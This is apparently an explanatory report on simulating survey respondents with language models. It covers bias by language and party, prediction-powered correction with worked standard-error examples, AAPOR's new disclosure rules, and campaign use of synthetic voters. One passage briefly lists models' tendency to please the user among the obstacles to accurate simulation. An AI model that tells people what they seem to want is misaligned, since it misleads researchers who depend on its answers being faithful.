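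The language of the prompt has a less consistent effect. In the European study, English prompts predicted vote shares more accurately than national-language prompts in Germany and Sweden, but slightly less accurately in France and Poland. Turnout predictions were generally worse in the national language. In South Korea, two models given Korean prompts made opposite errors on the 2025 presidential race. Qwen3 was 11.8 points too favorable to the progressive side, and EXAONE, a Korean model, was 17.2 points too favorable to the conservatives. Translating the prompt therefore doesn't reliably remove political bias.

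Votes are harder to predict when there are more parties, which helps explain why agreement was 46% in Germany and over 85% in the United States. But the number of parties doesn't explain why a regression did better than GPT-3.5 at predicting votes for the same parties, or why the simulations of Senate races, which estimated only the margin between two parties, were also inaccurate.

Weak party identity explains more of the evidence. GPT-3.5 did worst on the German parties whose voters often identify with no party or a different one. GPT-4 Turbo did poorly with the European backstories, which left out party identification. In the United States, where most voters identify with one of two parties, GPT-3's simulated votes and the 2026 Senate forecasts also did poorly among independents. A direct test would compare voters with equally strong party loyalties in several countries. If the models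 predicted them equally well everywhere, much of the accuracy of the American results would come from American partisanship.

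## Combining simulated answers with human ones

A pollster can interview some real people, compare their answers with the simulated ones, and subtract the average difference, rather than a standard bias, from the silicon sample's estimate. Researchers call this rectification. It costs more than a plain silicon sample, but the pollster no longer has to assume that a model that did well on one question will do well on the next.

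### Good enough, or corrected

Hullman and colleagues contrast statistical calibration with a more common approach, which they call heuristic validation. In heuristic validation, a researcher shows that simulated and human answers match in one setting, then relies on simulated answers alone in a similar setting. Argyle and colleagues had this approach in mind when they advised establishing a model's fidelity in a domain before using it there. In statistical calibration, the researcher collects human answers in the new study and uses them to estimate and remove the model's errors. Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploring ideas, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

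Their main reason is that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. In a simulation they cite, a model's yes-or-no labels were right 90% of the time, but a regression using them was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to a variable in the analysis, such as party, even if they cancel out overall. Researchers need human answers to the same question to rule out such errors, and once they have those answers, they may as well use them in the estimate.

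### The prediction-powered estimate

The best-known way to make the correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose a pollster has backstories for N people and interviews n others from the same population. The model simulates an answer for everyone in both groups. The estimate is

θ = (1/N) Σ_i f_i + (1/n) Σ_j (Y_j − f_j)

where f is a simulated answer and Y is a human one. The first sum covers the N people known only from their backstories, and the second covers the n people interviewed. For example, suppose 58% of 10,000 simulated voters choose the Republican. Among 500 people interviewed, 51% choose the Republican, but the model had predicted 57%. The model is six points too high, so the estimate is 52%.

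The correction removes the model's average error but adds some random error of its own, because it comes from only n people. The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Suppose a pollster has n = 500 interviews and N = 10,000 simulated votes, the real vote is evenly split, and the model's mistakes favor each candidate equally often. The interviews alone give a standard error of √(0.25/500), or 2.24 points. If the simulated votes match the real ones 85% of the time, as GPT-3's did in 2012, then Y − f is 0 for 85% of people and +1 or −1 for the other 15%, so its variance is 0.15. The standard error falls to √(0.25/10,000 + 0.15/500), or 1.80 points. Without the model, the pollster would need 769 interviews for the same precision, and this number is called the effective sample size.

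At 59% agreement, which is GPT-3's figure for pure independents in 2012, the variance of Y − f rises to 0.41 and the standard error to 2.91 points. The effective sample size falls to 296, so adding the simulation is equivalent to losing 204 interviews. In this example, the simulation helps only if agreement exceeds about 76%. Simulating more people makes little difference, because the correction is still estimated from 500 interviews. Even with an unlimited number of simulated voters and 85% agreement, the standard error would be 1.73 points.

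### How much weight to give the model

A tuning weight, λ, removes this loss. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, write the estimate as

θ_λ = λ · (1/N) Σ_i f_i + (1/n) Σ_j (Y_j − λ f_j)

Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, while setting λ = 0 uses only the interviews. The researcher estimates the variance from the data on the people interviewed and chooses the λ that minimizes it. In the evenly split example, the best λ is the correlation between simulated and real votes divided by 1 + n/N.

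| Agreement | Weight | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1 | 1.80 | 769 |
| 85% | 0.67 (best) | 1.63 | 938 |
| 59% | 1 | 2.91 | 296 |
| 59% | 0.17 (best) | 2.20 | 516 |

Using the best weight turns the loss among independents into a small gain and also improves the results with the good simulation. With a small human sample, the researcher can misjudge the best weight, so the combined estimate is only approximately guaranteed to do no worse than the interviews alone.

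By a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of interviews needed to estimate an average falls by roughly R², the share of the variation between people that the model explains. The digital twins that Ahn and colleagues examined explained 5.3% of the differences between people on held-back questions, which would reduce the number of interviews by about 53 in every 1,000.

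The method works with any predictor, so a language model should also be compared with cheaper ones. Using the regression that Ahn and colleagues fitted to the twins' own records would save about 154 interviews in 1,000. Pollsters already weight their samples by traits such as party and education, so weighting alone may supply much of the information that a simulation adds to an unweighted poll.

The form of the model's answers also affects how precise the combined estimate is. Suppose a policy has 60% support in one group and 40% in another of equal size, and the model always gives the majority's answer. At λ = 1, the variance of Y − f is 0.40, above the 0.25 for human answers alone. If the model instead gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the variance is 0.24. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) develops this idea by using the model's whole predicted distribution and estimating from the human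 sample how that distribution relates to people's answers.

### Whom to interview

The correction is valid only if the people interviewed resemble the population or can be weighted to resemble it. Suppose a model overstates a candidate's support by 2 points among people who follow politics and by 10 points among everyone else. If the two groups are equally large, the average error is 6 points. But if 80% of those who agree to an interview follow politics, the estimated error is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points, and the corrected estimate is still 2.4 points too high. More interviews of the same kind would reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

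Correcting a simulated estimate for a group requires human answers from that group. In Verasight's first test, GPT-4o-mini overstated disapproval of Trump by 5 points among all adults and by 15 among Black adults. Subtracting the overall error would have left the figure for Black adults 10 points too high. If 60 of 500 people interviewed are Black, a separate correction for them has a standard error of about 5 points, even if 85% of the simulated answers match the human ones. Rectification therefore helps little with the small and hard-to-reach groups that supporters of simulation often mention.

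The researcher also can't use the same human answers both to train the model and to correct its errors. A fine-tuned model predicts its training answers better than new ones, so its errors on them would look too small.

### Measured savings

Combining simulated answers with human ones has so far produced modest savings. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) proposed a mixed subjects design, in which a researcher plans the best combination of human and simulated participants for a given budget. They added 100,000 simulated decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, this raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, so the simulated decisions added no more information than 1,275 human ones would have.

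Krsteski and colleagues tested rectification on surveys with 100 human answers per question. The questions included how much people had eaten the previous day, whether they lived better than their parents had, and whether Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. The models were GPT-4o mini and three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Uncorrected simulations missed the true average by 35% to 86%, depending on the simulation method. With the tuned correction, the error was 3% to 5%.

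Most of that improvement comes from the interviews, because 100 representative human answers would have given an unbiased estimate on their own. The simulation can add precision, but it added little here. At λ = 1, the 100 human answers plus the simulation gave only as much precision, on average, as 57 to 68 human answers alone. Tuning λ raised this to between 101 and 107, and to 114 in the best case, where a model had described each person's eating habits from earlier answers. Krsteski and colleagues also found that, with a fixed number of human answers, researchers should use most of them for rectification and only a minority for fine-tuning.

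Hullman and colleagues give three reasons for such small gains. Models still predict individuals poorly, people answer the same question differently at different times, and the statistical methods don't yet use the data as efficiently as they could. Better models would help with only the first. They also ask whether a researcher with enough interviews to estimate the model's error reliably would be just as happy with the interviews alone. For many studies, a gain of a few percent won't justify the extra work, but it could for a health survey where each interview is expensive and precision matters.

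### How many people is a model worth?

When researchers have human answers only to similar questions, not to the new one, *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) limits how many simulated answers they may count. In the paper's example, 40% of people would answer yes, but 60% of simulated respondents do. The confidence interval is too wide to be useful with 6 or fewer simulated answers, and so narrow that it misses the true figure with 18 or more.

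To choose how many simulated answers to use for a new question, researchers first simulate answers to earlier questions with known human results. They calculate a confidence interval from the first k answers to each question and increase k until the intervals miss the human results too often. They then use the largest acceptable k for the new question. For yes-or-no questions, they also interpret this k as the number of people the model is worth.

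A simpler calculation shows why this number can be small. On an evenly divided question, a poll of 100 people has a standard error of 5 points, and a poll of 25 people has a standard error of 10 points. A model that is typically off by 10 points is therefore about as accurate as a poll of 25 people, even if it produces a million answers. The method by Huang, Wu and Wang guarantees coverage on average across similar questions, not for each question. The guarantee would not apply to a new question that is unlike the old ones, for example because it is about an event after the model's training.

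### Which uses need which evidence

Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) wrote *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* for a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). The report distinguishes three uses of simulated answers: testing a questionnaire, filling in missing answers and replacing respondents. The table adds a fourth, planning studies, which needs different evidence.

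| Use | What the simulation has to get right | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a questionnaire | Where the wording or logic fails | A human check of each problem it finds |
| Planning a study | The size and spread of effects | Results of similar human studies, then a new one |
| Filling in missing answers | Individual answers and how they relate | Known answers hidden from the model |
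| Estimating opinion | The share giving each answer | Human answers to the same question |

Testing a questionnaire with simulated respondents carries the least risk, because a researcher can confirm a broken skip instruction or an ambiguous term by reading the question, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. But deciding which of two wordings will raise support for a policy requires a prediction about people, so it needs a test with human respondents.

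Using simulated answers to plan human studies is riskier than it looks. Hullman and colleagues cite a test on 156 psychology and management experiments in which the best models reproduced 81% of the main effects, but simulations also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human study had found none. If a researcher used a model with both of these rates to screen 100 hypotheses, of which 20 were true, it would flag about 16 true ones and 66 false ones. About 20% of the flagged hypotheses would be true, the same share as before the screening. This calculation is pessimistic because it uses the highest rate in each case and assumes that the human studies were right, but it shows why reproducing known effects is poor evidence that a model can find new ones.

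To check how well a model fills in missing answers, researchers can hide some known answers and compare how accurately the model and standard statistical methods recover them. This test may not show how accurate the model is for people who skipped a question, because they may differ from those who answered it. Rothschild and colleagues warn that the risk grows when researchers simulate answers for groups with few or no human respondents. They also suspect that simulations are least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach.

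The best model for one use may be a poor choice for another. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, simulated more than 10,000 Europeans' attitudes to artificial intelligence and compared four language models with methods trained on the human answers. The table shows three of the results for general attitudes.

| Source of the answers | Correlation with individuals | Spread relative to people's |
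|---|---|---|
| Random forest trained on human answers | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The random forest predicted individuals best but produced the least varied answers, because it predicts something close to the average for people with the same traits. GPT-4.1 mini came closest to the human distribution overall. Claude best preserved which traits mattered most for people's attitudes. All four language models were too negative about specific workplace uses of AI, such as monitoring or automated dismissal. The error ranged from 0.26 to 0.69 points on a four-point scale and would not have shown up in a test of general attitudes alone.

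### The case for simulation

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in the position paper *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that researchers can already use simulations cautiously in pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. They identify five obstacles to wider use: too little variety, inaccuracy about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, humanlike results produced by nonhuman mechanisms, and poor performance outside familiar settings. They consider all five tractable and note that most studies have tried only a few of the available remedies.

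Some of the remedies conflict with how developers train assistants. A model that avoids stereotypes might make half of its simulated chief executives women, although about 90% of those at the largest American companies are men. Anthis and colleagues therefore recommend reducing only the biases that make a simulation less accurate. To counter a model's tendency to please, they suggest asking it to predict answers as an expert instead of playing a respondent. This fits the finding that the percentages a model states directly usually match human answers better than the answers it gives in role-play.

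Hullman and colleagues reply that even exploratory work suffers when a model predicts effects everywhere. Many real effects in social science are small, so a slight bias in the model can determine which hypotheses look promising. They suggest using simulations to rank possible designs rather than to estimate effects, and reporting the simulated ranking alongside the later human result. If many laboratories did this, researchers would learn how reliable such rankings are.

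### Measuring people or predicting them

A different objection would apply even to an accurate simulation. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) distinguishes a measurement, which must be tied to something that exists now, from a forecast of something that hasn't happened yet. Forecasting an election doesn't require talking to voters, and he considers language models excellent at prediction, but he doubts that their answers measure what the public thinks.

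Courtney Kennedy, vice president of methods at Pew Research Center, makes a related argument in the center's *Q&A* (2026). Kennedy says polls let people tell leaders about their hardships and what they want from government. She accepts that AI may in time imitate their answers more accurately, but says polling would still be about asking real people.

One reply is that polls already depend on models, but those models still start from current human answers. Few of the people pollsters contact respond, so pollsters adjust the results with assumptions about everyone else, as Recht himself notes. MRP goes further and estimates opinion in places where a survey reached almost nobody. Even after heavy adjustment, if the public changes its mind about a war tomorrow, the next poll can detect it, while a plain silicon sample can't unless someone gives the model new information. Rectification restores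 the link to current opinion, since a change in the human answers changes the estimate.

Kennedy's argument applies most strongly to published polls, which claim to report what the public thinks. It is weaker against researchers who use simulated answers to find confusing questions before interviewing anyone.

The polling-average site 50+1 gives a practical reason for excluding "synthetic polls", which is that its model couldn't estimate how much information such a poll contains, and therefore how far the poll should move the average. Including these polls could also add the language model's bias to the average. A rectified poll would partly solve the first problem, because it comes with an effective sample size based on human answers.

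### Professional rules

AAPOR members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June to cover simulated answers. The Code now defines respondents as human beings and says researchers should not use "poll" or "survey" to describe data created with AI. If a study mixes human and simulated respondents, its description has to make clear that not all of them were human.

Researchers also have to disclose how they generated the answers, how many human responses they collected, what they used AI for, and how and at what stage people checked its output. If they don't know some of this, for example because a supplier won't tell them, they have to say so. According to AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026), the duties to explain how artificial samples were created and to report the number of human responses are new.

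These rules let readers know what kind of data they are seeing but set no minimum accuracy, so a company could disclose everything about a simulation that is 15 points off and still comply. The Code also leaves unclear whether a rectified poll counts as a "poll". It reserves the term for data that come primarily from people, and an estimate from 500 interviews and 10,000 simulated answers could be classified either way. Most of the answers are artificial, but at 59% agreement and the best weight, the effective sample size is 516, so nearly all of the information comes from the interviews.

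### Simulated voters in campaigns

Campaigns use simulated voters differently, in private focus groups where a party tests its messages before using them. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab explains the rules his team proposed for parties. The team advises against using simulated groups to learn how people understand politics, because they lack the silences, embarrassment and body language of a real discussion. Whether a party should use them to test a message or a position depends on how serious a mistake would be and how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. The team sees almost no risk in using them for internal brainstorming, but too much in using them to decide whether to join an alliance.

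Novelli ranks personas that a chatbot invents as the least realistic and digital twins of real people as the most realistic. Twins raise legal problems because a campaign would have to copy identifiable people from their personal data. He prefers a simulated population that matches the electorate's overall traits without copying anyone. But such a population still represents unusual voters poorly, and they can matter a great deal in politics because they sometimes persuade others.

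A private focus group is also not subject to the checks that apply to a published poll. AAPOR's disclosure rules cover research released publicly or to a client, and an election result can't be used to tell whether a slogan would have worked better with different wording. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, told Karpas that she worries about politicians who consult AI about public opinion and then repeat its answers to the public. Voters might then mistake a simulated version of their own views for what other people think.
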